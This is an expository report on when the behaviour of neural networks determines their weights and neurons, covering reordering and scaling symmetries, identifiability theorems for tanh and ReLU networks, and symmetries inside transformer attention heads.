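# Whether behaviour alone determines neuron correspondences between independently trained networks

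## What would it mean to match the neurons of two networks?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data, can give the same answers even though the numbers inside them are very different. Researchers who study the insides of networks want to know whether neurons in one network still have counterparts in the other. If they do, much of the work on one network would carry over to the other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose to explain a large model by analysing a small one that solves the task in the same way. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) traces the question back to 2016, when researchers first paired up neurons across independently trained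 image networks. A narrower question is how much of such a pairing the networks' inputs and outputs alone determine.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. This report often uses two, ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is symmetric about the origin, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) (*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*).

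A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its outputs feed the next layer. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. For each input to the network, a hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which is that layer's representation of the input.

A parameterisation is one particular setting of all the weights and biases. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program measures the error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, moves all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a parameterisation, but the person using the network sees only its behaviour, the map from inputs to outputs. The two are easy to confuse because each parameterisation has exactly one behaviour.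 However, different parameterisations can have the same behaviour, even with only two neurons.

### One function, many settings of the weights

Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network has one input, x, and one hidden layer of two neurons. One neuron has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1; the other has incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight −1. The output is 0 for negative x, rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x.

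Swapping the two neurons gives −ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x), which is the same sum in another order. A less obvious rewriting is 0.5 ReLU(2x) − 3 ReLU((x − 1)/3), and three inputs show it at work:

| x | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0.5 ReLU(2x) − 3 ReLU((x − 1)/3) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 · 0 − 3 · 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 · 1 − 3 · 0 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.5 · 8 − 3 · 1 = 1 |

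At x = 4, the first neuron's activation is 4 in the original network, 3 in the swapped one and 8 in the rescaled one. Anyone comparing the first neurons would find a difference, even though all three networks compute the same function.

Both tricks are general. A network with one hidden layer can be written as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables (matrices) of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and σ applies the activation function to each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ does not change the output. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) explain why in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. Because σ treats every coordinate alike, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and the Pᵀ in the next layer then undoes the P.

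Positive scaling preserves the function of a ReLU network because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any α > 0. Let D be a diagonal matrix with one positive number for each hidden neuron. Replacing W₁ with DW₁, b₁ with Db₁ and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹ again leaves the function unchanged. The numbers must be positive because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). A tanh neuron can't be rescaled this way, but since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

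In deeper networks, the neurons of every hidden layer can be reordered and rescaled in the same way. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) gives the reordering rule for layer ℓ as W′ℓ = Pℓ Wℓ Pℓ₋₁ᵀ and b′ℓ = Pℓ bℓ, where Pℓ permutes the neurons of layer ℓ and is the identity at the input and output. For scaling, *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) assigns each neuron v a positive number λᵥ, equal to 1 at the input and output. The weight from neuron u to neuron v is multiplied by λᵥ/λᵤ, and the bias of v by λᵥ.

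A layer of h neurons can be ordered in h! ways. Piven and colleagues trained ten thousand small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. Each classifier therefore has (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, reordered versions that behave identically. Scaling turns each of these versions into a continuous family.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines three terms that make this precise. A symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged on every input. The orbit of a parameterisation is everything that symmetries can turn it into. Parameters are identifiable up to a set of symmetries if any two parameterisations with the same function lie in the same orbit, so that the function determines the weights except for changes made by those symmetries.

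The function f does not determine a network's weights up to reordering and positive scaling. The network 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x), which has an output bias of 1, also computes f. At −1, 0.5 and 4 it gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Its neurons are active below 0 and below 1, while the original neurons are active above those points, and no positive factor turns an incoming weight of 1 into −1. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) summarises theorems showing that a network's function determines the weights of tanh networks up to reordering and sign flips, but determines those of ReLU networks only under extra conditions.

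### Four claims behind the word "match"

Someone who reports that two networks match may mean any of these:

1. Same outputs. The networks give equal answers, either on a stated set of data or on every possible input. In the latter case they are functionally equivalent.
2. Same weights up to symmetry. Reordering, rescaling or some other symmetry turns one parameterisation into the other.
3. Same representation up to a change of coordinates. Some allowed transformation, say a reordering, a rotation or any invertible linear map, carries the activations of a layer in one network to those of a layer in the other.
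4. Same algorithm. The networks go through the same steps, at some level of description, on the way to the answer.

Two networks whose weights are the same up to symmetry compute the same outputs. If the symmetry is reordering or scaling, they also have the same representation, because both operations only relabel or stretch the coordinates of a hidden layer. But networks can share outputs without sharing a representation, or the reverse, as the toy network shows. The original hidden layer produces (0, 0) for both x = −1 and x = −2, while the mirrored version produces (1, 2) and then (2, 3). No change of coordinates can map (0, 0) to two different vectors, so the representations differ even though the outputs agree on every input. Conversely, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has the same hidden layer as f but computes a different function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe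 (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones, and found that networks can differ in either outputs or representation while matching in the other.

"Same algorithm" is the hardest of the four to state. Sun and Toneva consider the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or it can count and look for duplicates. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort and two that count, and generated a hundred variant networks from each. All six hundred networks exceeded 96% accuracy, so accuracy gives almost no information about which procedure a network follows. Whether the four sorting solutions are one algorithm or four depends on how finely one describes them, so Sun and Toneva tie their definition to a chosen level of abstraction.

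### The kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence is that two networks give the same outputs on a dataset. ReLU(x) alone equals f(x) for every x up to 1, so a dataset with no larger inputs cannot distinguish a one-neuron network from a two-neuron one. Differences that the dataset doesn't reveal can also be deliberate. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a house-number digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond, a planted trigger known as a backdoor. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change.

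Two networks that agree on a dataset may still differ on other inputs. Testing can rarely establish that they agree on every input, because there are too many, but a proof sometimes can. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate such agreement directly from the weights for a class of networks that multiply signals together instead of using the usual activation functions. Here, "behaviour alone" means outputs, whether on a dataset or on every input, and excludes evidence from inside the network.

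Most neuron matching relies on recorded activations. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran pairs of language models on the same text, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and computed the correlation between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. The matches are unaffected by either symmetry, as they should be, because the search covers all pairs regardless of order and correlation ignores positive scaling. Models with more neurons had more matches, but the number of matches grew only as the neuron count to the power 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore multiplies the matches by about 1.4 to 1.6, so the matched share shrinks. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no trend in size.

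Weights are stronger evidence still, provided the comparison allows for symmetry. An entry-by-entry comparison would treat f and its swapped copy as different. The last kind of evidence is intervention, which means changing an activation inside the network and observing the effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between correlation and intervention with a language model that refuses some requests. If certain activations in a layer correlate with refusal, an observer can predict refusal from them, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal under the conditions of the test, though other mechanisms may exist.

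This order is rough, because anyone with the weights can in principle run the network on any input and carry out any intervention, so the weights contain all the other information. Interventions come last because they test what a part does, which is seldom clear from the weights alone.

### Why separate training runs do not agree on neuron order

In the usual training procedure, only random starting weights initially distinguish the hidden neurons in a layer from one another. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* explains why this randomness is necessary. If all the neurons in a layer start with identical weights, they compute the same activation, receive the same update at every step and stay identical, so a layer of 256 neurons acts as one. Random starting weights prevent this, but they make the neurons differ in a different way in each run.

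Gradient descent then preserves this evenhandedness. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*, prove it in two steps. Let ζ be the list of hidden neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights. Under the usual random starts every ordering of ζ is equally likely. And a training step with step size γ and loss L satisfies

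P(ζ − γ∇L(ζ)) = Pζ − γ∇L(Pζ),

which means that reordering the neurons after the step gives the same result as reordering them before it. The loss depends only on the function, and the function does not change when neurons trade places. Every ordering therefore remains equally likely after one step, and so after any number of steps. Piven and colleagues extend the result to stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the common optimisers in practice, as long as the loss at each step and the rule for stopping ignore the order of the neurons.

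If two runs arrived at the same network apart from the order of the neurons, the chance that a layer of 32 distinct neurons came out in the same order both times would be one in 32!, or about one in 2.6 × 10³⁵. Whether two runs do arrive at the same network apart from order is an empirical question that the argument from randomness doesn't answer.

If we average the weights of f with those of its swapped copy position by position, without first matching their neurons, both neurons end up with outgoing weight 0. The averaged network then outputs 0 everywhere, although both original networks compute f. Lim and colleagues describe the same problem in full-size networks, where the average of two independently trained networks typically performs poorly, and reordering one network's neurons before averaging can remove the loss in performance.

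An experiment with starting weights confirms that the differences in neuron order come from random initialization. In *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry*, Al Ammiri placed fixed, non-random weights in set positions of the first layer, with only small random components in later layers. Two networks that started this way from different random seeds ended close together in weight space, while pairs with a standard random start ended about ten times further apart. Git Re-Basin, a method that searches for the neuron order that best aligns two networks, left the first pair's neurons in place but had to rearrange those of the standard pair.

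## If two feedforward networks compute the same function, how far can their weights differ?

In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output without loops. If two training runs produced feedforward networks that compute exactly the same function, their weights could still differ by reordering, rescaling or sign flips, and perhaps in further ways that leave a neuron of one network with no counterpart in the other. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have proved that such further differences are impossible under certain conditions, and have found examples where the conditions fail.

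Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out the redundancy in 1990. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, lists the symmetries that each common activation function allows:

| Activation | Reordering | Positive scaling | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | yes | no | no |
| tanh | yes | no | yes |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | yes | yes | no |
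| leaky ReLU, max(az, z) with a between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | no |

Sigmoid almost allows sign flips. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), a flip changes the neuron's contribution only by a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb. Scaling is more fragile because it depends on the activation having a single kink, at zero. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* gives the example of an activation that levels off at both −1 and 1. Doubling the incoming weights halves the range of inputs between the two kinks, and no change to the outgoing weights can undo that.

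What a symmetry acts on also depends on the architecture. A convolutional network slides the same filters across an image, so reordering and scaling act on whole channels (all the outputs of one filter) rather than single neurons. In a residual network, shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the input and output channels must be reordered and scaled together. Only the channels inside the block can change independently.

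The scale of a trained ReLU neuron, like its position in the layer, depends on the starting weights. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) studies gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps. For each neuron in a one-hidden-layer network without biases, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant during training. Rescaling a neuron changes this difference, so two runs that reach the same function from different starts will usually end with differently scaled neurons.

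### Tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann answered this question for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. A network is irreducible if no function-preserving change of its weights makes a neuron removable. A network with one tanh layer is reducible in three cases. A neuron's outgoing weights may all be zero. Its incoming weights may all be zero, which makes its activation a constant that a bias can replace. Or two neurons may have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases, so one neuron can replace both. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks with the same function have the same number of neurons, and that reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. The function of an irreducible network with h neurons can therefore be computed by exactly 2ʰ · h! settings of that network's weights.

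The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Let f(x) = c + Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ), and allow x to be complex. Tanh goes to infinity at certain imaginary numbers, the nearest to zero being ±iπ/2. Neuron i therefore makes f blow up at a column of points with real part −bᵢ/wᵢ, spaced π/|wᵢ| apart. The column's position gives the ratio of bias to weight, its spacing gives the size of the weight, and the strength of the blow-up gives vᵢ/wᵢ. These determine the neuron's parameters up to a sign, because negating wᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ together changes none of the three. In an irreducible network, no two columns coincide. Because f is analytic, its values on real inputs determine its values on complex ones, so the network's ordinary outputs contain all this information.

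Albertini and Sontag proved a similar theorem in 1993 for networks with feedback. For deeper tanh networks, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that, outside some exceptional settings of the weights, two networks with the same function have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips (summarised in Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*). So "the same neuron" has a precise meaning for tanh networks if their functions are exactly equal and neither network has redundant neurons.

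### How bends locate a ReLU neuron

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and the joins between the pieces show where its neurons switch on or off. With one hidden layer and two inputs, the function is f(x) = c + Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is a point in a plane.

1. Neuron i switches on where wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, which is a straight line across the plane of inputs. The function has a constant slope between such lines and bends along them, so anyone who can evaluate it can find these creases.
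2. The position of the crease gives wᵢ and bᵢ up to a common factor.
3. The sharpness of the bend gives vᵢ‖wᵢ‖, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ. Positive scaling leaves this product unchanged.
4. The bend doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. If the neuron switches on as x crosses the line, the slope rises from 0 to some value s. If it switches off instead, the slope rises from −s to 0. The change is s in both cases.

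*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) states as a lemma the general fact behind the fourth step, that the bends determine the function only up to adding one linear function across the whole input space.

In deeper networks, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives creased inputs, so its crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. With two or more inputs, the creases that run straight across the whole input space therefore normally belong to the first layer. One can find these creases, recover the first layer's weights, treat that layer's activations as the inputs to a shorter network, and repeat.

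Bona-Pellissier and colleagues turn this procedure into a theorem. They assume that someone knows the outputs on a region of inputs, and they require the following of each hidden layer:

- The neurons' lists of incoming weights are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A layer therefore can't have more neurons than the one before it.
- Each neuron switches on or off somewhere inside the region, or inside the set of activations that the region produces.
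- The later layers do not multiply the resulting bend by zero.
- The creases of later layers never line up into a complete flat surface, which would look like a first-layer crease.

If two networks with the same layer widths both meet these conditions and agree on the region, reordering and positive scaling turn one into the other. Those symmetries preserve the function everywhere, so the two networks also agree on every input outside the region.

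Phuong and Lampert (2020) also treated networks whose layers never widen. They proved that for each such architecture with at least two neurons per layer, there are some weight settings that the function determines, once exceptional competing networks are excluded. Rolnick and Kording (2020) allowed layers to widen and could recover the architecture along with the weights. But they needed to know the function on the whole input space, and they required each neuron's crease to meet the crease of every neuron in the neighbouring layers. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider the crease requirement strong, and give a small network (two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output) that meets their own conditions but neither Phuong and Lampert's nor Rolnick and Kording's.

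Grillo and Montúfar cover the widest range of architectures. If a network has at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer, some open set of its weight settings is identifiable up to reordering and positive scaling. An open set contains, for each setting in it, all sufficiently close settings. The family of functions the network can compute therefore has as many dimensions as the network has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden neuron. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights and biases, so its functions have 101,642 dimensions. The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem guarantees an identifiable open set for each such architecture, but does not show how large that set is or whether training reaches it.

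### Reflected neurons

Because the bends do not show which side is active, the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) can have the mirrored version introduced earlier. For every z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Applying this to both neurons gives

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = x + ReLU(−x) − (x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

In general, reflecting a set of neurons, so that each is active on the other side of its crease, subtracts the linear function Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summed over that set, from the network's output. Adjusting the output bias can correct for a constant but not a slope, so the reflection preserves the network's function if and only if Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0. For f, the sum is 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0.

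Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

The three incoming weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), sum to zero. Reversing the sign inside all three ReLUs and changing the −6 to −10 therefore leaves the function unchanged. At (3, 0), for instance, both versions give −5. The original network meets geometric conditions that an earlier lemma gave as sufficient for identifiability. Ramakrishnan concludes that those conditions can at best rule out other solutions near the original weights.

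Ramakrishnan also proves that, with one hidden layer, every symmetry apart from those due to reordering, scaling and redundant neurons comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The linear independence that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues require excludes reflections, because reflections require Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0, which is a linear dependence among the incoming weights. The network f can't meet that condition because it has two neurons and only one input.

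A small change to almost any weight destroys the cancellation, so few weight settings allow reflections. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* shows that, in almost every non-degenerate network with one hidden layer, reordering and scaling neurons are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. But some ordinary functions require the cancellation. If a network with one input levels off at both ends, its vᵢwᵢ must add up to zero, so one can reflect all its neurons at once.

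One could still pair the neurons of f with those of its reflection by matching their creases. A search for highly correlated activations would miss these pairs, because ReLU(−x) is zero whenever ReLU(x) is positive.

### Neurons to spare

Redundant neurons create much more freedom than reflections do. Each of these additions to f leaves the function unchanged:

- An unread neuron, 0 · ReLU(5x + 2). With an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can be anything.
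- A duplicate. The network can replace ReLU(x) with 0.3 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(x), or with any other split that adds up to 1.
- A cancelling pair, such as 4 ReLU(x + 3) − 4 ReLU(x + 3).

The weights can also differ at dead neurons, which output zero on every input considered. For example, if all inputs are below 5, ReLU(x − 10) is always zero, so its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the network's output. The same neuron is active when x is above 10, so whether a neuron is dead can depend on the inputs considered.

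Redundancy undermines the idea that each neuron has one counterpart. If one network has a neuron that computes ReLU(x) and the other has two that contribute 0.3 ReLU(x) and 0.7 ReLU(x), behaviour gives no reason to prefer either neuron as the match. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no counterpart, though it can still change the geometry of the layer's representation.

Şimşek and colleagues showed in 2021 that one spare neuron per layer is enough to join the separate reorderings of a network into a continuous family. Suppose a layer contains neurons A and B and a spare neuron C whose outgoing weights are zero. C's incoming weights can change until they equal A's, and A's outgoing weights can then shift gradually to C. A's outgoing weights are now zero, so A can replace B in the same way, and B can then replace C. This swaps A and B without changing the function at any point.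 Without C, no such path joins the two orderings of an identifiable network.

To recover an unknown network, Martinelli and colleagues trained a larger one to imitate it and then pruned the excess neurons. Some excess neurons usually remained.

### Hidden symmetries in deeper networks

In deep ReLU networks, ambiguity can remain even when no neuron is removable. Researchers use the name hidden symmetries for ways to change the weights, beyond reordering and positive scaling, that preserve the function of a particular network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a simple example with two hidden layers of one neuron each:

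ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) = ReLU(x − 1) for every a > 0.

The first neuron switches on at −a, where the second neuron is off, so the bend never reaches the output. This bend can lie anywhere below zero, and no test of the outputs will locate it.

Even the layer to which a crease belongs can be ambiguous. Adding 1 to another of their examples gives two deeper versions of f:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

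In the first expression, the first-layer neuron produces the crease at 0 and the second-layer neuron produces the crease at 1. The second expression swaps these positions. The original expression for f produces both creases in a single layer. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a similar pair of networks, one with one hidden layer and the other with two, to show that symmetries acting on one layer at a time can't account for every case in which two networks compute the same function.

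*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks that are not identifiable as a whole even though every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself, so checking each pair separately is not enough. Grillo and Montúfar prove that networks with hidden symmetries can fill an open set by constructing one. No narrower network could compute the same function as any network in this set, yet each function still has a continuous family of parameterisations. Sussmann's theorem that irreducibility is enough for identifiability in tanh networks therefore has no direct equivalent for deep ReLU networks.

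Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how common hidden symmetries are by approximating the functional dimension of networks with random starting weights. This involves nudging each weight in turn, recording how the outputs change on a set of inputs, and counting how many of these changes are independent. The largest possible count is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, and a lower count suggests a hidden symmetry. The experiments indicated that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider. These networks were untrained, so the trend may not hold for trained ones. Even the largest possible count can't rule out a reflection, which jumps to distant weights instead of changing them gradually.

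No hidden symmetry works for every network in an architecture. For example, a reflection needs Σ vᵢwᵢ = 0, and the sliding crease needs a second neuron that is off on the inputs the slide affects. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves that any sufficiently smooth rule that changes the weights of all networks in an architecture while preserving every function must combine reordering with positive scaling. Whether almost all deep networks with the full functional dimension are identifiable was still an open question in 2026.

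### Linear layers

Some hidden symmetries arise because part of a ReLU layer behaves linearly. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only numbers that are zero or positive. If its weights and bias are all positive, it is always active and its ReLU does nothing. Let z₁ and z₂ be the activations of two such neurons, with outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. Then

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ = v₁(z₁ + 0.1z₂) + (v₂ − 0.1v₁)z₂,

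so the first neuron can take on a tenth of the second if the next layer compensates.

In a fully linear layer, without any activation function, this mixing has no limits. A network with one linear hidden layer computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so that the input (3, 5) produces the hidden activations (3, 5). Let G replace the first coordinate with the sum of the two. The hidden activations become (8, 5), and G⁻¹ then subtracts the 5, so the output is still (3, 5). G could be any member of GL(2), the group of invertible 2-by-2 matrices, including a rotation.

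If all h hidden dimensions matter to the output (W₂W₁ has rank h), then every network of the same width that computes the same function comes from some choice of G. Behaviour still determines which input directions the hidden layer discards, because an invertible G can't restore a discarded direction or discard another. But it determines nothing about individual neurons, so the two hidden spaces can be matched only as wholes, not neuron by neuron.

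Rudolf Kalman proved the classical version of this result in the 1960s, for linear systems with memory. Such a system has a state sₜ, which follows sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Buₜ for inputs uₜ, and produces outputs yₜ = Csₜ. It is minimal if no system with a shorter state has the same input-output behaviour. If two minimal systems with matrices (A, B, C) and (A′, B′, C′) have the same behaviour, there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that A′ = GAG⁻¹, B′ = GB and C′ = CG⁻¹, so their states differ only by a change of coordinates. The eigenvalues of A, which describe how quickly the system's responses fade or oscillate, are the same in both.

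A ReLU prevents most of this mixing because it acts on each coordinate separately. With the G above and z = (1, −1), applying G first gives (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which G leaves unchanged. The two orders agree for every z only if G just reorders the coordinates and rescales them by positive factors. The activation function therefore gives the layer a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, and behaviour can determine individual neurons only because this basis exists.

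### Rebuilding a network from its answers

Several groups have turned these theorems into practical methods that reconstruct a network by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. For ReLU networks, one approach finds inputs on the creases, where the slope changes, and works back from them to the weights. *Sequencing the Neurome* (Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods had recovered one-hidden-layer networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. The deepest network they had recovered had five layers but only about 1,000 parameters.

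Goldfeder and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on creases. They trained several networks to imitate the unknown one, then queried it on the inputs where those networks disagreed most. With 5.5 million queries they recovered a network with 3,072 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, or about 1.6 million parameters. They also recovered one with seven layers, counting input and output. After they searched for the reordering and rescaling that best aligned each copy with the original, the largest error in any parameter was about 0.0001 in both cases. These networks are much smaller than language models with billions of parameters.

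Goldfeder and colleagues' experiment was small, but it shows that behaviour can determine neurons in some ordinarily trained networks, not only in specially constructed ones. The copies started from their own random weights, without access to the original's activations or training data, and still ended with the same neurons up to symmetry. However, the researchers knew the architecture, made assumptions about the starting weights, and could choose any inputs. Recovery sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and was especially difficult when they narrowed and then widened again.

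### From exact functions to trained networks

The theorems don't apply to two networks trained independently on the same data. Neither network learns from the other's outputs the way a copy learns from the original's, and the two usually agree only roughly, and only on inputs like those in the data.

One is that a dataset is a finite set of points. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues needs the outputs on a region with an interior, because a crease can hide between isolated points. At x = −1, 0.5 and 4, for instance, f has the same outputs as

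0.5 ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 1.5),

whose creases lie at −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. More data would separate these two functions but leave smaller gaps. Some results do work with finite sets of inputs, by showing that no other solution lies close to the original weights, scaling aside. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no result for deep ReLU networks that excluded distant solutions as well.

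Approximate agreement is a separate problem, and it remains even when one knows the outputs everywhere. One would like a guarantee that networks with nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights, up to symmetry. Mathematicians call this inverse stability, and in general it fails. Consider

n ReLU(x) − 2n ReLU(x − 1/n²) + n ReLU(x − 2/n²).

This is a spike of height 1/n with sides of slope n and −n. For n = 100 the output never exceeds 0.01, so the function is almost the same as that of a network whose weights are all zero. But to produce a slope of 100, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 100. As n grows, the function approaches zero while the weights grow without limit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that such sequences exist at any depth, for every activation in practical use, if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons. Other researchers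 have proved inverse stability for some one-hidden-layer ReLU networks without biases when slopes are compared as well as outputs. For deep ReLU networks, the question was mostly unexplored in 2023.

The theorems also assume that the networks have equal layer widths or no redundant neurons, and often both. Practitioners commonly give networks more neurons than a task needs, so some may be unused, duplicate others or cancel each other out. If two networks differ in width, no one-to-one pairing can include every neuron.

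Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also state their theorem in terms of training. Suppose one network generates the correct answers, and a second network of the same architecture learns to reproduce them with zero error over a whole region of inputs. If both meet the four conditions, the second must have the same weights as the first, up to reordering and positive scaling. If the error is above zero, the theorem does not bound how far apart the weights may be.

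## What can be changed inside a transformer without changing its outputs?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain feedforward layers like those above, whose neurons can be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled without changing the outputs. Much of the rest of a transformer consists of pairs of matrices with no activation function between them. As with linear layers, multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse can leave their product unchanged, so single coordinates between them have no counterparts in another network.

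### Attention heads

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Feedforward layers process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel.

Let Q, K, V and O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Q and K turn each token's vector into two shorter vectors, its query and its key, often of 64 numbers each. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. V gives each token a third short vector, its value. The head averages the values using the weights, and O turns the average back into d numbers. When the head updates token x, the score for another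 token y is

(xQ)(yK)ᵀ = xQKᵀyᵀ,

with both tokens written as rows, and y contributes yVOᵀ multiplied by its weight.

The query and key matrices, Q and K, affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA and K with K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. For example, a query of (3, 5) and a key of (1, 2) give a score of 13. If A replaces the query's first coordinate with the sum of its two coordinates, the query becomes (8, 5). The matching change subtracts the key's first coordinate from its second, so the key becomes (1, 1) and the score is still 13.

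V and O likewise affect the output only through the product VOᵀ, so a second invertible matrix B can be chosen freely. The order of the heads also doesn't matter, because the layer adds their outputs.

Some descriptions allow fewer changes to the queries and keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies the same matrix to both, so it allows only rotations and reflections. The survey by Zhao and colleagues changes the keys to cancel the change to the queries, as above, which allows any invertible matrix.

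*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that an attention layer has no other symmetries under two conditions. All four matrices of every head must have full rank, so that the head uses all its dimensions, and no two heads may have the same QKᵀ. Two heads that shared it would give the same attention weights on every text, so any part of one head's VOᵀ could be moved to the other without changing the layer's output. Only a negligible set of weight settings violates these conditions. If two layers that meet them give the same output on every sequence, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying one A and one B per head turns the first layer into the second.

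The behaviour of two equivalent attention layers therefore determines which of their heads correspond, and corresponding heads put the same weights on the same tokens. But it doesn't determine any correspondence between individual coordinates of their queries.

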